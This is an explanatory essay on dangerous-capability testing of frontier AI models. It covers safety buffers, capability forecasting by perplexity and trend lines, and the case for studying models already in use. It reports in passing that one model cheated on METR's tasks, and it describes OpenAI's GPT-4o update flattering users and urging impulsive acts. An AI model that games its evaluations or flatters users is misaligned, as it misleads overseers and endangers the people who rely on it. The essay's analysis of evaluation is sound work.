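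Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, replied that getting companies to pause voluntarily had never been a core goal. METR's original proposal included an escape clause for a company whose rivals were racing ahead, and he regretted that Anthropic had given the impression of a firmer promise. He also said that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging, so there was an "enormous amount of pressure" inside the company to conclude that it had not. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result, but a promise that gives a company a strong reason to misread its tests can make them less useful.

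People may also keep moving the threshold as models approach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines what developers would have promised in 2020, such as pausing if a model showed deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developer's aims. Its author thinks that models have already done these things or come close, and that companies should therefore pause now. The author chose these promises with hindsight, and people in 2020 might have chosen different ones. But the exercise suggests why a written threshold is better than a general intention to stop when things look dangerous.

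### Human psychology and bacteria

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that researchers could have learned much from the models of 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down AI progress, but said a pause three years earlier would have made little sense because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. Studying their alignment during a pause, he wrote, would have been like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks current models can teach researchers far more about how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

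Amodei was talking about pausing to study alignment, not about testing for dangerous abilities. Barnes had held a similar view about alignment in 2023. ARC Evals considered the models safe because they could not do the dangerous tasks, and whether they would refuse had little bearing on that judgment. Studying a model that invented its own search results could teach researchers little about how a capable model would behave.

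His comparison is a weaker objection to capability tests, because evaluators can write a task that no model can yet do, have people attempt it to check that it is possible, and keep it until models improve. But it is hard to find a test's flaws by running it on weak models. Evaluators practising on GPT-4 could have guessed that a later model might cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's tasks, but they would have had much less chance to see the cheating and fix the tests.

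### What the preparation produced

Defenders of the early tests can point to what the tests led to, including the founding of METR. OpenAI and Anthropic developed their own versions of METR's replication tests, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). GovAI considers METR's proposed safety policies to be a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

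The policies also seem to have changed what companies did. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons. Karnofsky believes that without the policy, its models would be less resistant to attempts to get around those filters. He is less sure that the policy helped security, and worries that focusing on theft of the model weights led the company to neglect more ordinary protections. Painter saw companies hire more people for safety and security once they realised that missing protections could delay their next model.

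Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the company an early warning. The model did not reach any of the company's thresholds, but its hacking ability had risen significantly. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Google would have had no reason to do this if it had used the tests only to decide whether to release the model.

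The specific tests and thresholds lasted less well. Painter came to think that automated AI research was a more important danger sign than self-replication, which ARC Evals had started with. The thresholds also failed to create the agreement their creators had hoped for. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold that models would cross early enough for harm to be prevented, but with evidence clear enough to persuade governments to act.

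Most of this evidence comes from people who designed the policies or work for the companies that adopted them, and nobody can observe what those companies would have done without them. They might have built some of the same filters anyway, to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity. Still, Anthropic needed people, procedures and working filters in May 2025, when it could no longer show that its models were safe without them, and it had spent the previous 20 months preparing. There is therefore fairly good evidence for practising on weak models and building safeguards early, but much less that advance promises would stop a company from building a more dangerous model.

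## Can tests on today's model show what the next one will do?

A developer that wants its protections ready in time has to predict what its next models will do from tests on weaker ones. It can test at regular steps as models grow, look for simpler abilities that should appear before dangerous ones, extend the trend in past scores, or estimate success at a dangerous task from a general measure of ability. Each method depends on an assumption about how quickly and smoothly models improve.

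### Regular tests with a safety buffer

The simplest method involves very little forecasting. A developer tests a model, trains it further or builds a bigger one, and tests again. It assumes that nothing dangerous appears between tests. Developers can space the tests by effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, a training run of the same size with that method counts as twice the effective compute. A company that spaces its tests this way rather than by the calendar has to test more often when it progresses faster.

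A reassuring result has to hold until the next test, and people may discover new methods after a model's release. Both are reasons for a safety buffer between the point that triggers the alarm and the point of real danger. According to Barnett and Thiergart, Anthropic's first policy and Google DeepMind's framework discuss such a buffer explicitly, while OpenAI's framework and a later version of Anthropic's policy depend on one implicitly.

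The buffer has to be at least as wide as the progress a developer makes between tests, and it has to leave enough time after the alarm to put protections in place. The developer therefore still needs some forecast of progress to choose a width.

### Abilities that should come first

When a dangerous task is still too hard for every existing model, evaluators can test for precursors, which are simpler abilities that a model should gain before the dangerous one. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can hide a back door in a complicated program.

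*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how a future model could cause harm, decide which abilities it would need before it could do so, and design safe tasks that measure those abilities. If a model succeeds at these tasks, the developer stops development or release until it has taken enough precautions.

Testing for a precursor can fail to give warning if the dangerous ability follows it so closely that both appear between two tests. More frequent testing would help with that, but not if one underlying improvement produced both abilities at once, or if a model found a way to do the dangerous task without the precursor.

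In hacking, the expected order has held so far. A model took over AISI's small, weakly defended network in April 2026, months before any model took over the hardened one. People could have used the April result as a warning, although they could not have worked out from it how many months they had.

### Extending a trend

The trend in past scores can suggest when future models might reach a given score. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. These models work through intermediate steps before they answer. Models without such reasoning improved by 6 points a year.

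Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024 and scored 130. A forecaster who added 6 points a year to that score would have expected 142 in June 2026, but the best score by then was 162, from Claude Fable 5. A forecaster in August 2025 could have come much closer. A straight line from o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, through GPT-5 reaches about 162 in June 2026.

Anyone may not have actually made either forecast, and the second was partly lucky, since o1-mini's score is uncertain by a few points. But the comparison shows that extrapolation did well while developers kept improving models in roughly the same way, and badly when they found a new way. A forecaster could not have known from the scores before September 2024 that reasoning models were about to arrive.

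Forecasters can check whether a trend has already changed. Epoch AI fitted several curves to past results on four measures of ability and compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. This check needs results from several models released after the change, so it gives little warning.

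METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR first estimated that it doubled every seven months. It noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but it had only six models to judge by. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours in August 2025. Doubling every seven months from there would give about 10 hours by November 2026, while doubling every 3.6 months, METR's recent estimate, would give about 40. By that November, the best models could do tasks that take a person about a working week, which fits the faster rate.

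The difference matters for an assessment that is supposed to stay valid for some time. In its August 2025 assessment of GPT-5, METR tried to cover OpenAI's further development as well as the model itself, and judged that a catastrophe was unlikely. The wider scope was sensible because a company may already be training and using a successor while outsiders are still testing the model it plans to release.

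How long such a judgement lasts depends on the pace of progress. Six months after GPT-5, the horizon would be about 4 hours at the slower rate and 7 hours at the faster one, so the conclusion that models could not yet do a week's work would hold at either rate. After 15 months, the two horizons would differ by a factor of four, and the conclusion would be wrong at the faster rate. An assessment that covers future development therefore needs an expiry date, probably quite an early one.

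### From general ability to a particular task

A high score on a general index does not by itself show that a model can do a particular dangerous task. To connect the two, forecasters can use a logistic formula:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bx))

Here p is the model's chance of success at the task and x is its general ability. The number a reflects how easy the task is, and b how sharply success rises with ability. Forecasters choose a and b to fit the results of existing models, then put in the x they expect for the next one. The same formula can be written with the odds of success on one side:

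ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + bx

The left-hand side is called the log-odds. Each extra unit of x adds b to the log-odds, but the chance of success rises slowly near zero, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. A model's general ability can therefore improve steadily while its success at one task seems to appear suddenly.

Suppose x is the number of fourfold increases in effective compute, and a model now succeeds at a dangerous task 2% of the time. The developer tests after every fourfold increase, raises the alarm if the success rate reaches 10%, and thinks real danger begins at 50%.

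| Added to the log-odds by each fourfold increase | Now | After 4 times the compute | After 16 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 13% | 53% |
| 4 | 2% | 53% | 98% |

If each increase adds 2, the buffer works. The next model scores 13% and sets off the alarm, and the developer has until the model after that to prepare. If each increase adds 4, the developer sees a score of 2%, carries on, and finds at the next test that its model has skipped the alarm range of 10% to 50% and is already past the danger level.

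The developer could fix this by testing after every doubling of compute instead of every fourfold increase, since each doubling would add only 2. Or it could lower the alarm threshold to just under 2%, but evaluators would then need about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at that rate, and the alarm would often go off for models that were far from dangerous.

All of this assumes that the developer knows how steep the curve is. The 2% score is the same in both rows of the table, so the developer can't work out the steepness from that score alone. Evaluators could also test an earlier model with a quarter of the compute, which would succeed about 0.3% of the time if each increase adds 2 and about 0.04% of the time if it adds 4, but telling those rates apart would take thousands of attempts. The steepness is therefore hardest to measure while models are still bad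 at the task, which is when a developer most needs to know it. Evaluators can estimate it from easier tasks that seem to need the same skills, but that means relying on precursors again.

Real curves can be at least as steep as the one in the bottom row. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on AISI's hardened network. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months later, and it succeeded in every completed run.

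### Pachocki's proposal to track perplexity

The formula also needs a good measure of general ability for x. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do the same for every token in a long text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

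log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Researchers also call this number the loss. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of internal code that it had kept out of training. The table gives the values that KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reported and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The third column converts each value into a kind of average probability that the model gave to the correct next token. For example, a loss of 0.99 becomes e^(−0.99) ≈ 37%.

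| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Big gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
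| A future model | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects it to change the field |

Pachocki mainly argues that models quickly come to score near the maximum on tests of particular tasks, while perplexity has remained a useful measure for years. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor models has reached a specific milestone.

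Loss appeals to forecasters because it is fairly predictable. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

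But a developer also has to predict which abilities will come with a given loss. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks that perhaps nobody is testing for them today. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. A developer deciding how to protect its next model needs to know whether the model will be able to break into a hospital's network. To predict that from perplexity, the developer would need to know a and b for that task, and it can learn those only by testing models on the task.

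### How much perplexity leaves out

Perplexity also does not measure what developers add after pre-training. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, have nearly the same perplexity. They score 126 and 153 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so anyone tracking only perplexity would have thought that OpenAI was barely making progress.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure this gap. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, models gained 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. Roughly half of the progress (52%, plausible range 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than better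 prediction. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to closed models. If it does, someone who forecasts from perplexity alone will predict only about half of the actual progress.

Some of the other objections are less serious. Each company measures perplexity on its own data, and models split text into tokens differently, so the published numbers are hard to compare. A forecaster who follows one company's models over time can mostly ignore this. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that OpenAI's use of code exaggerates recent progress, because newer models train more on code. Ivanov got much the same results with code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, which is fairly reassuring. A company could also make a dangerous model look weak. Ivanov's example is a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Such manipulation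 matters much more for an enforceable limit than for a company's private forecast.

Even the trend in perplexity is currently hard to extend. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's next range, would take about five months at the new rate and about three years at the old one.

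Which rate to use depends on why the change happened. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then fixed its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the recent rate is temporary. gw does not claim to be certain, but thinks anyone with a more dramatic explanation should have to rule this one out.

The indexes of general ability did not show the same break. On 5 December, METR offered a hypothesis to explain the gap, that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For now, forecasters who use perplexity can reach quite different conclusions about the same models from those who use test scores.

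### Seven assumptions behind a forecast

Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that developers should have to state and justify the assumptions behind their forecasts. The two listed seven such assumptions and thought developers could not yet justify most of them.

| Assumption | Could developers justify it in 2024? |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant way the next models could cause harm | Not yet for misuse by people, and not feasibly for models acting on their own |
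| The test tasks are a good measure of the precursor abilities | Perhaps for misuse, but unclear for models acting on their own |
| A model cannot gain the dangerous ability without the precursors | No |
| Evaluators draw out the precursor abilities fully | Perhaps for misuse, but unclear for models acting on their own |
| The gap between precursor and danger is wide enough for a test to fall inside it | No |
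| Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, including data and methods as well as computation | Perhaps, if developers report honestly |
| The resulting forecasts are accurate | No, because nobody had a track record |

A safety argument of this kind needs all seven to be true, so moderate confidence in each is not enough. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance of all seven being true would be only 48% (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). In practice they are probably not independent, because a developer that tracks its methods carefully is also likely to test carefully.

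The assumptions matter less for misuse than for models that act on their own. If a model turns out to be unexpectedly good at helping people make weapons, the developer can still discover this after training and withhold the model, as long as nobody steals it first. But a model that acts against its developer's intentions could do harm during training or internal use. Testing the finished model might be too late, so the developer has to rely on a forecast. Barnett and Thiergart found the assumptions hardest to justify for these same risks.

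Barnett and Thiergart set a high standard because they were asking when a forecast could show that it is safe to continue, and they thought development should halt otherwise. People can use rougher forecasts for other purposes. A company that thinks there is a 30% chance of needing much stronger security within two years has a good reason to start hiring security staff, even if it can't rigorously justify a single row of the table.

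### How late a warning can come

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models mathematically how far test results lag behind an AI system's real abilities. It ranks all dangerous abilities on one scale of severity. Each test can detect danger up to a certain level, and evaluators use the highest level detected by any test as their estimate. Because tests sometimes miss an ability, the estimate is usually too low.

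In the simplest version, tests cover the whole scale equally well. The chance that evaluators have noticed a model crossing a threshold is then

P = 1 − e^(−kd)

where d is how far the model has gone past the threshold and k is how sensitive the tests are. Suppose that k is 1 and that one unit of d is the progress from one fourfold increase in effective compute. When a model has just reached the threshold, the chance is zero. One unit later it is 63%, after two units 86%, and after three units 95%. On average, the estimate is about 1 ÷ k, or one unit, below the truth. Tests that were twice as sensitive would halve the delay.

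The same formula gives the width of a safety buffer. To have a 95% chance that the alarm has gone off by the time a model becomes dangerous, a developer needs a buffer of three units when k is 1, but only one and a half when k is 2. A developer can therefore make up for poor tests with a wider buffer, but improving the tests is probably more attractive, because a wide buffer means taking precautions for models that are still far from dangerous.

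Gaps in the tests are a bigger problem than low sensitivity. If no test is hard enough to reach the threshold, evaluators will never see a model cross it, however capable the model becomes. This happens when models saturate every available test. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests near the ability of the best existing models, which keep the estimate up to date, and much harder ones, which limit how late evaluators can discover that a model has crossed a threshold. They also warn that competition between companies can prevent people from building good tests or acting on the results.

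Bova and colleagues' model assumes that a test never detects a danger that isn't there. Real dangers also don't fall neatly on one scale, since an AI system can be excellent at hacking and mediocre at laboratory work. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers will usually be hard to work out accurately. So their model is useful for deciding where to add tests, but not for calculating how many months late a real warning would be.

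### How forecasts have turned out

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the *Financial Times* that predicting the abilities of an untrained model was "like a fun guessing game". Barnett and Thiergart, who quote the remark, wrote a year later that no track record of forecasts existed. There is now a short one, but few of its forecasts directly concern dangerous abilities.

In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. After only one year, this forecast was about two years too slow for mathematics, even though OpenAI had the best information about its own models. KIberblick reports that once OpenAI staff switched to the model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing open problems appeared one after another in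 a single chat thread.

The same document predicted that systems would "soon" do tasks that take a person days or weeks. A year later they could do a week's work, so the prediction was correct, but "soon" is so vague that it would have been hard to call the prediction wrong.

Some people outside the companies predicted better, including Luca Righetti and Buck Shlegeris, who were about right on biology. But they only predicted when existing tests would stop being informative, which is easier than predicting when a model will become dangerous.

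There is hardly any record of forecasts of when models will reach capability thresholds. The closest example is from April 2025, when OpenAI wrongly expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. The error may reflect slow revision of the framework as much as poor forecasting, but a company that foresaw the date would have had a strong reason to finish the revision in time.

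In most of the clear misses, progress was faster than people expected, which would be a reason to make buffers wider than the best estimate suggests. However, the sample is small and comes from a period when progress was speeding up. If gw is right that some of the latest burst is temporary, forecasters who adjusted fully to it could overestimate future progress.

### Sudden gains and faster research

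A safety buffer measured in training compute does not protect against gains from other sources. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case from CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests. At first, GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of the test's buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it succeeded on 71% with a single attempt and on 100% with several.

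The rise from 5% to 71% adds about 3.8 to the log-odds, nearly as much as a fourfold step adds in the steeper row of the invented example, and it happened with no further training. A developer that tested only when its training compute increased would not have tested again. Some frameworks rightly count improvements like this as effective compute, but people can work out how much to count only after seeing the improvement.

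AI-assisted research creates a different problem because it shortens the time a given buffer provides. Suppose again that effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year. A fourfold increase then takes about seven and a half months. If AI doubles the speed of progress, the same increase takes less than four months, so the developer has half as long to respond even though the buffer is the same size in terms of compute.

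Anthropic needed 20 months to prepare the safeguards that it switched on in May 2025. At the normal pace in this example, effective compute would grow about 40-fold in that time, and at double the pace about 1,500-fold. No existing test can plausibly give a reliable warning that far ahead. AI might also speed up the work on safeguards, which would reduce the problem, but some protections require new buildings, hardware or staff, and laboratory trials with human volunteers still take weeks.

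This is a practical question because METR estimates that AI may already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the estimate as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He also argued that the speed-up is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large acceleration, although such a shortage could still slow progress later. Pachocki thinks AI research could see a burst of results like the one in mathematics as early as 2027.

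The cause of the speed-up is less certain. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at each company's scores on Epoch's index separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once and then continued at a steady rate. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's acceleration, because they were not good enough in 2024 to have caused it. Perhaps Anthropic sped up because it made the same change to its training, only later.

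These explanations have different consequences for anyone designing a buffer. If each company's progress has sped up only once, a developer can measure the new rate and shorten its testing intervals once. If AI-assisted research keeps speeding up progress, any fixed interval will eventually become too long, and so will any interval based on last year's rate. Scores on Epoch's index are too sparse and noisy to show which is happening. A developer can watch its own research more closely than outsiders can, so it is better placed to notice a further acceleration, and it could test its internal models every few weeks as a precaution. But the tests that are practical to run that often are mostly automated, and many of those are already saturated.

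## What is the case for putting existing models first?

Because developers have trouble predicting what their next models will do, some people would rather concentrate on the models already in use. Their reasons differ. Some think that ordinary AI products do harm that nobody tests for. Others think that no test of a model by itself can show whether it is safe. Still others trust evidence about a real model more than forecasts about one that does not exist yet. Since autumn 2026, they have also been able to point to criminals using AI to break into computer networks, often with models that are far from the newest.

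### Harms that the tests do not cover

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited a 2021 paper on language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", by Gebru, Bender and colleagues. Their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), argued that hypothetical risks from powerful AI were distracting people from the harm that companies were already doing. It listed the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Margaret Mitchell, one of those colleagues, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

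Gebru and colleagues also said the letter exaggerated what AI systems can do. They thought such hype leads people to trust chatbots too much, and to hold the machine responsible instead of the company that built it. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for what their products produce.

More testing would not achieve all of this. A test of a finished model can't show how a company treated the workers who filtered disturbing text for it. So part of the argument is that dangerous-capability evaluations take up too much of researchers' and regulators' limited attention, whichever models they test.

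Evaluators who prepare for future models can reply that a catastrophe would hurt the same people, and that a government can regulate data collection and test for weapons knowledge at the same time. The accusation of hype is also weaker for hacking now that models can take over a hardened network without help. But the harms that Gebru and colleagues listed never depended on how capable models would become. The statement did not measure those harms or compare them with the damage a catastrophe might do, so it shows more convincingly that the tests leave those harms out than that those harms matter more.

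*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) gives a more systematic account of what is missing. It divides safety evaluation into three layers. Capability evaluation covers what a system produces, such as how often it states falsehoods. Human interaction evaluation covers what happens when people use the system, including whether they believe the falsehoods. Systemic impact evaluation covers the effects on society. Assessing misinformation requires all three, because the damage depends on how many people rely on a model and whether they believe it, as well as on how often it is wrong. Even a model that is rarely wrong could do a lot of damage if millions of people rely on it.

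The laboratory trials with novices test human interaction, so evaluators of dangerous capabilities already do some of what Weidinger and colleagues wanted. Systemic impact is harder to include in their evaluations because nobody can observe a model's effects on society until many people are using it. Evaluators can therefore study these effects directly only in existing models.

### The flattering GPT-4o

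On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o, the default model at the time. Users soon found that it praised almost any idea they had, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas. A week later, OpenAI's review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that such behaviour could affect people's mental health.

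OpenAI's automated tests of the update's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

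A new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was probably part of the cause. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their approval can learn to agree. The trial with users was badly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings, and a more flattering model would get better ones.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. It then promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let behaviour problems block a launch, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions.

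A dangerous-capability evaluation would not have caught the problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which was the model's tendency to flatter people rather than a dangerous ability. ChatGPT had 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), so even rare effects mattered. If flattery had led one in 100,000 users to make a disastrous decision, that would have been 5,000 people. This rate is invented, and OpenAI's review did not estimate how many people the update had harmed.

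People who put catastrophes first can answer that OpenAI noticed the problem within days and reversed it, but that nobody could reverse the release of a dangerous virus. They would spend scarce testing time on irreversible harms and leave the rest to monitoring after release. OpenAI takes a similar view in its review, saying that it tests extensively for the frontier risks it knows about and that real-world use helps it notice subtler problems.

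This is a reasonable way to divide the work, as long as the company controls the weights and watches for the right signs. But the committee that judges whether a model has crossed one of OpenAI's capability thresholds for severe risks could make the same mistake, because it also has to weigh test scores against experts' doubts.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a broader objection in March 2024. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they argued that a model's safety depends mostly on where and how people use it, so testing the model alone can rarely show whether it is safe.

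Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful attachment or link. The email might mention an urgent deadline, as many genuine work emails do. The danger is in the attachment or link, which the model doesn't have access to when it writes the email. To be sure that a model couldn't write phishing emails, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

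Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same difficulty in biology, where most questions a bioterrorist might ask are also ordinary questions about laboratory work. Even a model that refused to write anything false could help with disinformation, because true but misleading stories can be more effective. They cited research finding that such stories had 50 times as much effect on vaccine hesitancy as false ones.

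They therefore wanted most defences, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites, to be placed where attacks arrive. They allowed a few exceptions, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They limited the argument mainly to misuse by people.

*CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating AI risk, makes a similar point more formally. It defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour, which depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A model's risk can therefore change with its surroundings while its weights stay the same. If every hospital fixed a flaw that a model could exploit, the model would be less dangerous to hospitals, but its score on a test containing that flaw would not change.

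*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, accepts several of these points but rejects the general rule. It argues that some protections work best in the model and others in the surrounding system, so developers have to decide case by case. When the inability argument works, safety is a property of the model.

The phishing example also fits the models of 2024 better than those of 2026. A model that writes one email sees only a fragment of an attack, while one that takes over a whole network sees nearly everything it does there. But even that may not reveal whether the user is a criminal or a security company hired by the network's owner. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger about a user's intentions than about a model's abilities. It also has little bearing on cases like the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved no malicious user.

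### Comparing a release with what people can already do

If a model's safety depends on its surroundings, an evaluator has to ask what releasing it would change. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing tools and models allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk and applies them to two uses of open-weight models.

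| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the threat | Hackers, small groups or states find flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target people they know, or public figures |
| 2. Assess the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already exist, and one bot had made over 100,000 images |
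| 3. Assess the existing defences | Layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws, and the same automated tools | Websites can take images down, but the software is everywhere |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known successful use of open models by attackers | Many real cases, and people without expertise can now target a specific person |
| 5. Ask how easily defences could improve | Defenders can use the models too | Very hard, since some of the models run on a phone |
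| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. Those six studies could not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk to society, though this did not make them wrong. For example, a study might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses but not check whether the same information is on Wikipedia.

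The method favours existing models because its fourth step requires evidence of what a model has actually added. It also leads to different priorities from those in the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In early 2024 it gave fake sexual images priority over hacking, whereas the severe harms these companies test for include hacking but not fake sexual images.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risks, and that it cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of. Its conclusions also go out of date. The researchers expected marginal risk to change as models improved, and they rated it low for hacking on the assumption that defenders would stay ahead. In September 2026, Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that attackers could use AI more freely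 than defenders could.

This is an awkward problem for open-weight releases because nobody can take them back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) agrees that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. But it warns that a comparison on the day of release does not show how much harm the model could cause later, for example after people train away its protections. A developer that publishes weights because the marginal risk is low today is therefore also predicting that it will stay low.

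### Small additions and a growing total

The marginal risk of each release can stay small while the total risk grows. Suppose that each company releases a model only if it raises the expected harm from AI by no more than 10% compared with the models already available. If each release adds the full 10%, the expected harm will be 1.1^10 ≈ 2.6 times its starting level after ten releases and 6.7 times after twenty, even though every company has followed the rule.

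Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call this a "boiling frog" dynamic in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They found that developers compare their models with various baselines, including human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. The last two are the most troublesome because they change with every release.

Some companies' frameworks explicitly include a comparison with competitors' models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one under which the marginal risk of a release is probably low if other models are similarly capable and have few protections. Under its own framework, Google considers whether another company has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker protections. Under such rules, the first company to release a dangerous model makes it easier for others to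 release theirs.

A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, avoids this. In the example, the tenth model would show a rise of about 160%, which would be hard to miss. But withholding that model would prevent only the last 10% rise, because the other nine would still be available. Comparing a model with existing ones is therefore the right way to estimate what a single release changes, while a fixed baseline is better for a government that wants to know whether the public is becoming less safe. A company that reports only the comparison with existing models leaves out the trend.

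### Evidence that people can check

Anyone who doubts a claim about an existing model can ask to see the test, run it again or try a harder one. A claim about a model that doesn't exist yet is much harder to refute, which makes exaggeration easier. Gebru and colleagues' accusation of hype was partly about this.

Forecasts can also give a company a reason to delay. If it expects the danger to come from a later model, it can put off expensive protections without denying that they will be needed. In a small example from OpenAI, researchers were studying sycophancy but had not yet added it to the checks that every release had to pass.

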